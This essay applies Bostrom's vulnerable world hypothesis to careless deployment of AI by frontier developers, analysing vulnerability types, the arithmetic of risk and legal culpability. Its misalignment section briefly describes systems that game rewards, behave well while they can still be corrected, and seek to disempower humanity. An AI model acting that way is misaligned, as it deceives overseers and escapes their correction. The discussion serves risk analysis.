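# Shaping AI developers' dispositions as a remedy for careless deployment

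## The vulnerable world hypothesis and careless AI deployment

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless people first greatly change how they govern the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named and defined the idea in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), and asked how a civilisation could protect itself from its own inventions. One protection he considered was changing what people want, so that those able to do the damage choose not to. He thought this might help a little but could not be relied on for much.

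That verdict is less obvious for artificial intelligence. Only a handful of organisations can build the most capable systems, they are well known, and the people who run them mostly do not want a catastrophe. The worry is largely that they will be careless. Carelessness has to do with disposition, meaning how an actor tends to choose in a given situation, which depends on preferences, beliefs about risk and habits. The question is whether anyone can change AI developers' dispositions to make them more careful, and how much that would protect everyone else.

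### The urn of inventions

Bostrom pictures human creativity as drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is an idea, discovery or invention. People have no way to put a ball back once they have drawn it. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and many have been some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, and he attributes this to luck because he sees little sign that technology policy has been especially careful or wise.

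He admits that the picture is crude in some ways. Inventions rarely come as a complete surprise, so he later gives the balls textures that hint at their colour. He also replaces the single hand with a crowd of prospectors all reaching in at once.

To show what a black ball might look like, Bostrom rewrites the history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever had one. He imagines instead that passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could not have explained the danger to his colleagues without spreading the secret. If a government had closed the physics departments, physicists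 would have wondered why, and some would have guessed right. Confiscating glass and batteries would have come too late to save many cities, and some of the glass would have escaped the search. In the version that Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities, give up electricity and glass, and live under constant police searches, with execution on the spot for anyone who keeps the forbidden materials. The world avoided this history because the physics happened to be different, not because of anything Szilard or anyone else did.

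### The hypothesis and its terms

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce a set of capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition".

The semi-anarchic default condition is Bostrom's name for the present world order. It has three features:

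1. Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or a small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
2. Limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, least of all where states think their vital security is at stake.
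3. Diverse motivations. A large population of people and states act from the usual wide range of human motives. Many of them care a good deal about money, power, status or comfort, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. He calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

The word "semi-anarchic" therefore refers to states' incomplete control over individuals as well as the absence of a world government. Even a well-run state that does its best to prevent murder has some murders. Such gaps in control are tolerable as long as one person can do only limited harm.

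Bostrom defines devastation as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts for over a decade. The first figure is more than double the share of humanity that died in the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. In the Great Depression, world output fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less. Bostrom deliberately set the threshold below human extinction because he wanted to know when the prospect would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies such as mass surveillance, and he considered the deaths of more than a billion people sufficient.

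He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilisation would not necessarily be doomed, because the "unless" clause leaves a way out.

### Four types of vulnerability

A black ball could do its damage in several ways, and Bostrom distinguishes four types.

A Type-1 vulnerability is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual alone makes devastation extremely likely, such as the "easy nukes" in the glass-and-metal story. A more destructive technology can qualify even if it is harder to use. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build a small bomb, but civilisation probably would not last long if the same people could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release.

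In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilisation and face incentives to do it. The example is "safe first strike", a version of the Cold War in which missile submarines are easy to track and launches are hard to detect, so the side that fires first survives fairly well and the other is destroyed. Mutual fear is enough to lead to war, even if neither government is unusually wicked.

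In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined damage is devastating. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming", in which the climate is so sensitive to greenhouse gases that everyday driving, farming and manufacturing heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius. Real forecasts are closer to three degrees.

A Type-0 vulnerability is a technology with a hidden risk that, by default, leads to accidental devastation when the technology is discovered. In the "surprising strangelets" scenario, a high-energy physics experiment starts a process that turns ordinary matter, including the whole planet, into an exotic form called strange matter. Physicists' analyses give this a negligible chance, but analyses can contain mistakes. For example, in 1954 American scientists calculated that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb would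 yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of its two lithium isotopes would not contribute.

Not every accident belongs under Type-0, and the reason matters for AI. Bostrom reserves Type-0 for plain bad luck, where the actors would have gone ahead even if they had been well coordinated. His example of a different kind of accident comes from the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that it would not, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if they had left a 1 per cent chance, with ten more years of study needed to settle the question. The project's leaders would presumably have wanted the whole world to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not. Nobody would have wanted the disaster, but the pressure to proceed is that of Type-2a,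 and the harm is a risk externality, a risk that one actor creates and others mostly bear.

In note 29 to this passage, he offers a race to develop machine superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, as a real case of Type-2a. Competition could make the leading developer choose between launching its system before it is safe and giving up the lead to someone willing to take greater risks.

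### Four routes to stabilisation

To stabilise the world, in Bostrom's sense, is to leave the semi-anarchic default condition far enough behind that a vulnerability does not turn into a catastrophe. He considers four routes:

1. Restrict technological development.
2. Change the population of actors so that it no longer contains the usual wide range of human motives.
3. Establish extremely effective preventive policing.
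4. Establish effective global governance.

Bostrom concludes that only policing and global governance together would give a general ability to deal with black balls. Both are strong measures. He illustrates thorough policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, software analyses the footage as it arrives, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. At about 140 dollars per person per year, he estimates, monitoring all of humanity would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He takes no position on whether anyone should build such a system, and he lists ways it could go wrong, including a despotic government that nobody can ever remove.

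It is worth checking whether a gentler remedy than these could provide some of the same protection. Bostrom calls changing what actors want "preference modification," and he judged it hard to carry out and at best a very partial protection. The rest of this report applies the idea to AI developers, but considers their whole disposition, including their beliefs and habits as well as their preferences. A developer can become more careful without wanting anything new, by understanding the danger more accurately or acquiring better habits.

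### Misaligned AI, and why someone might deploy it

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The problem is its goals rather than a lack of skill, just as a grandmaster who loses a game on purpose is still good at chess.

Misalignment is hard to avoid for two main reasons. People care about so many things that any list of goals given to a machine will leave something out, and the machine will neglect whatever is missing. Even a good set of goals also has to work in situations that never came up in training. Developers already see small versions of both problems. For instance, systems trained by reward sometimes find a way to collect the reward without doing the task. Developers mostly fix such faults by trial and error, which could fail with a very capable system. A system whose goals conflict with its developers' goals has a reason to behave well while they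 can still correct it, so good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence that it is aligned. After a bad enough failure, developers might also have no chance to try again.

The philosopher Leonard Dung (2024), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, sets out how this could end in disaster on a large scale. By disempowerment he means that humanity permanently loses the ability to determine its own future, with extinction as one form of it. His argument has four substantive premises:

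1. By 2100 humanity will be able to build AI that could disempower it.
2. If humanity can build such AI, someone will build it, because of incentives and coordination problems.
3. Some of this AI will be misaligned, since alignment looks like a hard technical problem and many actors might be building.
4. Misaligned AI of this kind will try to disempower humanity, because doing so is useful for a large range of goals.

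The conclusion then follows almost by definition, because Dung calls an AI capable of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed when it tried. The argument can be useful even to a reader who is not certain of every premise. Someone who gave each premise a probability of 80 per cent, assuming the ones before it, would give all four together about 41 per cent. The premises are open to dispute. The first relies on the expectation that AI will keep improving as developers train larger models, and the third would weaken if methods that work on today's systems also worked on much stronger ones.

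The second premise matters most for the question of dispositions. One incentive behind it is money, since AI that could do most human work would be worth an enormous amount. Another is military, since rival states want such AI for their armed forces. Developers can build something dangerous without intending to, by aiming for the most capable system they can get. The coordination problem is that a developer who holds back alone may give another the lead.

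One objection is that hardly anyone wants to lose control to a machine, so if the danger is real, nobody has an incentive to build one. Dung replies that the danger is neither obvious nor certain. Reasonable people can disagree about whether a particular system is a threat, and if enough organisations can build one, some will badly underestimate the risk. The second premise therefore depends partly on what developers believe and how they act on it, and it would be weaker if developers were more careful. How much weaker depends on how many developers there are, because a single careless one could be enough to make the premise true.

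Deployment here means putting an AI system to use, whether inside or outside the developer's own organisation. A company that uses an unreleased model to work on its own code has therefore deployed it. Deployment is careless when someone takes less care than the risk calls for but does not want the harm. One developer might get clean results from its safety tests and never ask whether the system could tell it was being tested. Another might see worrying results, put the chance of disaster at one in a hundred, and go ahead because a competitor will launch next month. Both are careless, although the first has not noticed the risk and the second has knowingly accepted it. In both cases, most of the people who would suffer had no part in the decision.

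### The frontier developers in late 2026

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains the most capable AI models of its time. *Leading AI companies*, a page by the research institute Epoch AI, attributes the most powerful systems to "a handful of companies and research labs". Based on its estimates, Epoch AI (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI as the developers with the most computing power in 2025 and 2026. These estimates cover only American companies so far, and the institute notes that the leading Chinese laboratories compete globally with fewer resources.

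The newest flagship models come from the same few companies. According to the trade blog TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within nine days of each other that month, and the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen4-Max in between. Developers make deployment decisions often. The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counted 44 major models released by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta from the start of the year to 18 November, nearly one a week.

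## Bostrom's case against changing preferences

Bostrom uses "preference modification" to mean changing what people want while the number of people stays roughly the same. He deals separately with coordination, which makes many independent actors behave like fewer. He thinks changing preferences could achieve almost nothing against some types of vulnerability and a great deal against others. His summary is more pessimistic than some of the analysis before it, and the more hopeful part of that analysis is the part that applies most closely to AI.

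### Type-1: when one destroyer is enough

In a Type-1 vulnerability, the danger comes from the apocalyptic residual. If the technology is powerful enough, one member can do all the damage alone, so persuading 99 out of 100 would achieve nothing if the hundredth went ahead. The "easy nukes" scenario would take more people, perhaps one in each of several hundred cities, but Bostrom still considers that a very low threshold. He finds it hard to imagine shrinking the residual enough without re-engineering human nature worldwide.

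Bostrom also estimates that halving the residual would plausibly cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. He gives the reason for this estimate but leaves out the short calculation behind it.

Nobody knows how destructive the next black ball will be. If a technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, Bostrom treats it as roughly equally likely that the person could kill a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The more people each destroyer can kill, the fewer destroyers it takes to devastate civilisation. If every tenfold step is equally likely, the number of destroyers needed, K, has a log-uniform distribution, which means K is as likely to fall between 1 and 10 as between 100 and 1,000.

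Suppose that K could lie anywhere across D of these tenfold steps, or orders of magnitude, and that the residual has N members who all act. Devastation follows if N is at least as large as K. Let N start at the top of the range, so that devastation is certain whatever K turns out to be, and then halve it. This saves only the cases where K lies between N/2 and N. On a logarithmic scale that gap has a width of log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301, out of a total width of D. The probability of devastation therefore falls by 0.301/D, which is 10 per cent for D = 3 and 5 per cent for D = 6. Larger cuts in the residual do better, but slowly:

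| Residual falls to | Risk removed if D = 3 | Risk removed if D = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| one half | 10% | 5% |
| one tenth | 33% | 17% |
| one hundredth | 67% | 33% |

Across Bostrom's own list, the number of destroyers needed to cause devastation varies by about three orders of magnitude. His threshold for devastation, the death of 15 per cent of humanity, is now about 1.2 billion deaths. If each destroyer can kill a million people, reaching it takes about 1,200 destroyers, while at the other end of the list it takes one.

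The result also depends on where N starts. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which would be over 8,000 people. If they all had the technology and used it, halving their number to 4,000 would not reduce the risk, because 1,200 would already be enough. Halving helps more when the residual is small. With K between 1 and 1,000 and only ten destroyers, it cuts the risk from 33 per cent to 23 per cent, a reduction of almost a third.

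The log-uniform assumption is the easiest step to challenge. Someone with good reason to think that K was close to the residual's present size would expect much more from halving the residual. Bostrom says only that one should "arguably" spread the probability this way. But it is hard to see what could justify a narrower guess about a technology that nobody has invented yet.

### The exception for small groups

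Bostrom makes an exception for technologies that are hard to use at first. For several years, only trained scientists in one kind of laboratory might be able to misuse a new biological technique. Screening job applicants more closely could noticeably lower the chance that a destructive person gets hold of it, and the delay would leave time to set up more lasting protection.

Some screening of this kind already exists. Since the anthrax attacks of 2001, American institutions that handle dangerous pathogens have had to assess the suitability of staff with access to them, and federal agencies vet the same people. Bostrom sees two gaps. Countries do not coordinate their rules, so a bad actor can look for a country with laxer ones. The rules also focus on samples of microorganisms, although information and techniques are increasingly the greater worry.

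Screening changes the mix of preferences among the people with access by keeping some people out, without changing anyone's preferences. An AI company can do the same when it decides whom to hire and promote, and it can also try to change the preferences of the people it already employs.

Changing dispositions also reduces risk more when there are few developers. Suppose five developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe through carelessness. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. If every developer halves its own chance, the total falls to 23 per cent, a cut of 45 per cent. With fifty developers, the same improvement only lowers the total from 99.5 to 92 per cent, a cut of 7 per cent, which is within Bostrom's range of 5 to 10 per cent. These probabilities are invented, but the contrast does not depend much on the exact values.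 Bostrom's range is for a large number of possible destroyers, so it does not apply to AI developers while only a handful of companies can build systems capable of causing a catastrophe.

### Type-2a: a few powerful actors

The powerful actors in a Type-2a vulnerability are usually states, and there may be only two of them. Bostrom is much more hopeful here, and thinks it could help a great deal if even a few of these actors became more peace-loving. The "safe first strike" world would be far less alarming if the two sides felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

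A government in that world strikes because it fears that the other side will. Suppose that striking first would do it 10 units of harm and that suffering a strike would do it 100. Striking is then better whenever the government puts the chance of an attack above 10 per cent. A government that puts the chance at one in a thousand has no reason to strike. If the other side knows this, it has less to fear and less reason to strike. The weapons are the same, but the change in attitudes has removed most of the incentive to use them. Bostrom expects such a change to be difficult, though less difficult than persuading almost every member of the apocalyptic residual.

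This matters for AI because the race to build superintelligence is Bostrom's own example of a real Type-2a vulnerability. The comparison with the nuclear story is imperfect, because fear is the main reason to strike first in that story. An AI developer also expects money and prestige from being first, and would want them even if it trusted its rivals completely.

### Type-2b: ordinary temptation

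For Type-2b, Bostrom imagines a slightly harmful action, open to almost everyone, that saves each person a fraction X of their annual income. If half the world's population takes it, civilisation is devastated. At X = 0 hardly anyone would take it. As X rises more people do, and at some value of X half the population does.

Bostrom guesses that this value is small, perhaps less than 1 per cent of income, or under 300 dollars for someone earning 30,000 dollars a year. The guess fits with how little most people give to global charity. He admits that people might give up more to avoid contributing to a harm than to do some good, in which case the value could be higher.

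Now suppose that people become so much more altruistic that the value doubles from 1 to 2 per cent. This change prevents disaster only if the technology saves people between 1 and 2 per cent of their income. If it saves them half a per cent, too few would have been tempted even before the change, and if it saves them 5 per cent, more than half are still tempted.

Bostrom does not estimate how likely that is, but the method used for Type-1 gives a rough estimate. If the gain could be anywhere from 1 to 100 per cent of income, with equal probability for each tenfold step, the narrow band would hold about 15 per cent (0.301/2) of the dangerous cases. Achieving even this would be hard, because advertisers, religious organisations, social movements and schools already compete to shape what people want.

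For all the types together, Bostrom grants only that preference modification could be a "useful adjunct" to other means of stabilisation. He goes a little further in note 38, where he suggests that if many people became slightly more benevolent, society might become cooperative enough to support stronger governance, even if the change was too small to stop any particular person from doing damage. The percentages above don't include this indirect effect. It could matter for AI, since a developer that became slightly more worried might still launch its system but stop opposing a law that would bind all its competitors.

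### More caution and more risk assessment

Bostrom treats caution separately from changing preferences, in a list of specific countermeasures that also includes secrecy and restricting access to materials. He calls more caution and more risk assessment a "weak and limited" strategy. One actor's caution would do basically nothing about a Type-1 or Type-2b vulnerability and might not help much with Type-2a. It could help with Type-0 accidents, but only if less careful actors do not go ahead soon afterwards. Risk assessment lowers the risk only if it leads someone to take another protective step. According to note 41, it can even raise the risk by producing information that helps people do harm.

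Bostrom's dismissal of caution need not conflict with his hopes for more peaceful states. He dismisses caution by a single actor, whereas in his example of peaceful states, Finland and Sweden, both sides are peaceful. He does not discuss what would happen if every member of a small group became more careful, which is the case that matters for AI developers.

Bostrom gives two more reasons for doubt in note 40. First, more caution in general may not be desirable, and it might be better to encourage it only where something could go extremely wrong for the whole world. Second, in coordination problems, the risk-taker gains profit or prestige while most of the risk falls on others. Urging such people to be careful may not work, because they would still gain from taking the risk. Bostrom concludes that the solution may have to be stronger global governance.

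The physicist Michael Nielsen takes a similar view in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023). He wants self-interest as well as altruism to support collective safety, which markets undersupply. He suggests considering a tax on AI danger, like a carbon tax. He also describes superintelligence as a collective action problem, in which everyone has an incentive to help build it even if the shared risk is enormous.

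Both arguments apply to a developer that understands the danger and goes ahead for the money. They are much weaker for a developer that has misjudged the danger, because better information could change its decision without a tax or a treaty.

In note 34, Bostrom answers the excuse that "somebody else will" develop a technology anyway. If a scientist's work made no difference to when the discovery arrived, it would be a waste of time and the scientist should stop for that reason. If it does make a difference, holding back causes some delay, and even a month could matter when a technology carries a serious risk every month until defences are ready. This is a better case for restraint by a single actor than "weak and limited" suggests.

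Note 39 is less encouraging about scientists' record of withholding findings, which it shows to be poor. Szilard persuaded some physicists not to publish on nuclear fission, but others wanted to see their work in journals or regarded openness as sacred. More recently, a public debate over whether to publish certain results on avian flu may have drawn more attention to them than publication would have. Bostrom fairly cautions that a fully successful effort to keep a discovery quiet might never appear in the public record.

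### Can anyone shrink the residual?

The most direct reply concerns Type-1. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković objects to treating the apocalyptic residual as a fixed list of people. He asks what experiences put someone on it, and his main answer is totalitarianism. Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and invites aliens to invade. Ćirković proposes that totalitarian regimes and ideologies have similarly radicalised a significant fraction of the real residual. Governments could therefore reduce the residual by opposing totalitarianism and deradicalising the people it has affected.

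Ćirković supports this with the novel and with scholarship on totalitarianism, but does not say how large the fraction is. By Bostrom's arithmetic, if totalitarianism accounted for half of the residual and a programme won back every one of those people, the risk would fall by the same 5 to 10 per cent as before. If it accounted for nine-tenths, the risk would fall by 17 to 33 per cent. Real programmes would presumably miss many people. Ćirković accepts that the residual may never reach zero, but says that deradicalisation would still help in "buying a little time".

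Bostrom thinks that even a Type-1 catastrophe probably takes some minimum number of people working together. If that number were between ten and 1,000, the range would shrink to two orders of magnitude, and halving the residual would remove 15 per cent of the risk, which is noticeably more than Bostrom's figure but still modest.

Ćirković also warns of a vicious circle in which mass surveillance gradually leads to totalitarianism, which radicalises more people and so enlarges the residual. This is less alarming than it sounds because, by the same arithmetic, doubling the residual would add at most 10 percentage points to the risk when D = 3, and nothing if there were already enough destroyers. The stronger objection to surveillance is that despotism would be terrible in itself.

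Ćirković's other proposal is to map possible technologies and locate the black balls in advance, so that researchers could avoid them. He grants that this could count as risk assessment. If governments and funders used the map to steer research, it would meet Bostrom's demand that assessment lead to action. But a would-be destroyer might also use the map to find black balls, which is the danger in note 41. Ćirković offers both proposals as additions to Bostrom's framework, and neither overturns the case against relying on preferences to address Type-1 vulnerabilities.

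Before Bostrom's paper appeared, philosophers were already debating moral enhancement, a more radical way to change people that uses technology, such as drugs, to improve moral behaviour or motives. *Probing the risks of moral enhancement* (Fabiano, 2018) argues that it could reduce a wide range of extreme risks, including nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Dealing with these risks takes cooperation between very large groups, but humans evolved to cooperate in small ones, and ordinary moral education might be too slow or reach too few people. Yet Fabiano concedes that, for several of these risks, one rogue nation or group would be enough to undo everyone else's cooperation, which is essentially Bostrom's objection for Type-1.

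Moral enhancement might also have uneven effects. In *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks*, Torres (2017) argues that biological enhancement could make some kinds of malicious agents more dangerous while reducing the threat from others. If so, an intervention that halved one part of the residual could enlarge another, which would make the total benefit even smaller than 5 to 10 per cent.

Fabiano also has a warning about Type-2a, where Bostrom was most hopeful. A drug that made individuals more cooperative could also make them more parochial, meaning more loyal to their own group at the expense of outsiders, and so increase conflict between groups. Peace between Finland and Sweden depends on goodwill between the two countries, and Finns could become much kinder to each other without increasing that goodwill. Similarly, if an AI company's staff grew more devoted to their colleagues and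 shared mission, they might become keener to beat rival companies.

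## How carelessness differs from malice and from competitive pressure

A developer who does not want a catastrophe might still deploy a dangerous system for any of four reasons:

1. Mistaken estimate. The developer believes the system is safer than it is.
2. Habituation. The developer has taken similar risks many times without an accident and no longer reacts to them.
3. Too little weight on harm to others. The developer understands the risk but does not care enough about the people who bear most of it.
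4. Fear of a rival. The developer would prefer to wait, but expects a competitor to go first.

Malice differs from all of these because a malicious actor wants the harm or uses it as a means to something else, such as extortion.

One way to tell apart the reasons for a risky deployment is to ask what would make the developer stop. A developer who had underestimated the risk would stop if given accurate information. One who cares too little about others would stop if it had to bear all the harm itself, and one who fears a rival would stop if every rival reliably agreed to wait. Habituation is harder to detect, because people who are used to a risk can give the correct figure for it when asked and still not act on it.

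Habituation is also easy to mistake for learning. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. Suppose the driver has already made the jump safely twenty times. Even if each jump carries a 1 per cent risk, the chance of surviving all twenty is 82 per cent, so a clean record is weak evidence of safety. A driver who at first thought the jump equally likely to be perfectly safe or to carry the 1 per cent risk should now think it 45 per cent likely to carry that risk, down from 50. Most drivers would probably feel much safer than that. When this happens across a whole organisation, it is called normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a departure from safety rules because nothing has gone wrong yet.

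The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 per cent chance of extinction from AI development for its benefits. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because at 2 per cent per release, extinction becomes more likely than not after 35 releases. Nobody has shown that any model released so far carried a risk anywhere near 2 per cent, but a limit that sounds strict for one release can still allow a very high total risk across the industry.

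The third reason applies even to a developer with no competitors. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that deploying a possibly misaligned system can be rational for the developer and very bad for society if the developer's incentives leave out most of society's losses. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, although he would not forbid a release on that figure alone, because decision theorists still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms. A chief executive who considered only their own life would count just a millionth of an expected death, and might accept that risk for very little money.

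Häggström also asks why the leading companies go ahead, and suggests four motives: the thought that someone else will do it anyway, the belief that humanity needs their company to get there first, a macho confidence that they can handle it, and ordinary commercial incentives. He rules out ignorance because the companies' leaders have spoken publicly about the danger, but this seems too quick. Someone can believe that AI might cause extinction and still badly underestimate the risk from their own next model, and confidence is itself a mistaken estimate if the company cannot handle the danger.

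*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) offers a rival classification that does not separate indifference from competitive pressure. It sorts large-scale harms from AI with a decision tree, based on whether one identifiable group created the technology and whether its creators expected a major impact, expected a substantial risk, or intended harm. The tree usefully divides mistaken estimates into two kinds. An advice chatbot that over half of young adults unexpectedly start using is "bigger than expected", while an email assistant that slowly teaches its users to distrust each other is "worse than expected". But a developer that foresees serious harm without intending it is always classed under "willful indifference", even if it cares a great deal and goes ahead only out of fear of a rival. Making such a developer kinder would achieve little, because it lacks a rival it can trust.

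### Blame and intention

Criminal law has its own way of sorting people by state of mind. The *Model Penal Code* is a model statute for American legislatures, and England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, reviews the law in twenty-five states whose provisions on culpability it influenced. Section 2.02 defines four mental states, which Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* ranks from most to least culpable:

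| Mental state | What it means when the crime involves causing a result |
|---|---|
| Purposely | Causing the result is the person's conscious object |
| Knowingly | The person is aware that the conduct is practically certain to cause it |
| Recklessly | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it |
| Negligently | The person should be aware of such a risk but is not |

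Under the Model Penal Code, recklessness and negligence both require a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. Careless deployment covers both. An accident that follows ordinary, responsible scrutiny is neither reckless nor negligent, and corresponds to Bostrom's Type-0 vulnerability, which requires "zero ill-intentioned actors".

Levels of culpability rank developers by blame, which is a poor guide to danger because a negligent developer can do as much damage as a reckless one. There is no separate level for fear of a rival. That fear is relevant only to whether a risk was "unjustifiable", because a developer can argue that competition made the risk worth taking.

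Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, draws a simpler distinction between agential terror, in which someone means to cause a catastrophe, and agential error, in which someone causes one by accident. The word "error" understates the fault of a developer who knew the odds and went ahead, but the distinction does separate malice from everything else. Torres argues that far more people could cause a catastrophe by accident than would do so on purpose. That does not settle which group poses more danger, because the danger also depends on how likely each person is to cause a catastrophe. A thousand careless people with a 0.1 per cent chance each would cause one catastrophe on average, while ten malicious people with a 50 per cent chance each would cause five.

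Malicious actors can also be careless. A doomsday cult might release its pathogen too early, or a state that wanted to dominate the world might deliberately start a nuclear war but misjudge how many missiles it could fire without causing a nuclear winter.

In a second article, *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres (2016) objects to improving people at all, on the grounds that moral character does not appear to be connected with avoiding errors. If so, kinder developers would make just as many mistakes. This is a good objection to relying on preferences alone. It is weaker against changing beliefs and habits, since a developer can learn to check its work without becoming a better person.

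### Hard cases

Suppose a developer thinks its next system has a 20 per cent chance of causing human extinction, and deploys it. The developer does not aim to cause extinction and is far from practically certain that it will, so it acts recklessly if the risk is unjustifiable. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on states' duties under international law, argues that designers who proceed despite a grave risk should bear heightened responsibility, and that the system being too complex to predict does not excuse them.

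The developer's best defence is that a rival would have been worse. Suppose the developer's system carries a 20 per cent chance of causing extinction and the rival's carries 40 per cent. If deploying first keeps the rival from deploying at all, the developer has halved the risk. If the rival deploys anyway and the two risks are independent, the total is 1 − 0.8 × 0.6, or 52 per cent, and the world would have been safer had the developer stayed out. The defence therefore depends on whether going first stops the rival, and the developer has every reason to want to believe that it does.

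Some people might not regard the end of humanity as a loss. Garrison Lovely's *My cover story in Jacobin on AI, capitalism and the x-risk* quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, as saying that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". The Google co-founder Larry Page has reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist". Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price that describes such views as a niche position with influential believers.

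None of these remarks shows that the speaker would deploy a system he expected to kill people. A developer who deployed one to replace humanity would be acting purposely, because the legal test is what someone is trying to bring about, whether or not they consider it bad. A developer who deployed one without minding the deaths would be an extreme case of giving too little weight to others. A more accurate estimate of the risk would not help in either case, and might even encourage the developer to deploy.

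Publishing a model's weights on principle is more sympathetic. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run or modify the model. Bostrom describes a precedent from the late 1970s, when the magazine *The Progressive* published secrets of the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, believed that secrecy helped the nuclear establishment avoid challenge. Someone who publishes weights may similarly believe that openness makes everyone safer, for example because more people can work on defences, and may sometimes be right.

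Each holder of a dangerous secret can decide alone whether to reveal it. Bostrom calls this the unilateralist's curse, in which people share the same goals but judge the evidence differently, so even a very unwise action becomes likely if enough of them are able to take it. If ten developers could each publish a dangerous model, and each had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one would publish is 65 per cent, even though each might be a fairly good judge. They would need the habit of holding back when most equally informed colleagues think they should.

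Perhaps the hardest case is a developer that sees strong signs of misalignment but sincerely believes its system is aligned. Under section 2.02(7) of the Code, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it does not exist. This developer would therefore not "know" that its system was misaligned. It would not be reckless either, because it would not be consciously disregarding any risk, so at worst it would be negligent. Yet if the true chance of extinction were 20 per cent, it would be at least as dangerous as a developer that knew the figure, and probably more so, since it would see no need for precautions.

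### Whether liability changes a disposition

Lawmakers can avoid asking what the optimist believed by dropping the requirement of a guilty mind. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers such strict liability for developers whose AI agents put society at risk, by analogy with British rules on chemicals that escape into waterways or the air. One claimed advantage of strict liability is that it encourages vigilance. The paper also gives the counterargument that researchers are already trying to make their systems safe, but twenty years of work have not eliminated jailbreaks, the tricks that get around a model's safeguards.

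Liability directly changes a developer's payoff. Suppose a release would earn 1 billion dollars and has a 1 per cent chance of causing 200 billion dollars of harm, an expected harm of 2 billion. A selfish developer would release the system if it were liable for none of the harm, but not if it were liable for all of it. Its concern for other people would be the same in both cases, and it would release the system as soon as the law was repealed. An optimistic developer who put the chance of harm at zero would expect to pay nothing under either rule.

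Over time, liability could also change a developer's disposition. A company might hire people to look for faults to satisfy its insurer, and those people might find problems that change the managers' minds. Staff might also get used to stopping launches. Evidence of a changed disposition would be that the company stayed careful after the threat of liability ended. Even without such a change, the incentives liability creates can be enough to prevent harm, as long as the law stays in force and the developer has the money to pay damages.

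### The argument in five premises

The case for making AI developers more careful needs five things to be true:

1. Most of the danger comes from people who do not want the outcome.
2. These people are few and identifiable.
3. Others can change their beliefs, habits and priorities.
4. The change survives competition.
5. The change lasts long enough to matter.

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness and AI safety, gives some support for the first premise. It attributes many of today's most pressing AI risks to casual abuse, inappropriate deployment and well-intentioned developers. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also expects many people to have strong incentives to deploy imperfectly aligned systems, though it warns that a malicious person might deliberately build a power-seeking AI. Neither work measures how much of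 the danger comes from each source. Evidence that most of it came from malicious users, or from developers who wanted AI to replace people, would refute the premise. The premise could also be partly true. If carelessness caused half the danger, halving carelessness would remove only a quarter of the total.

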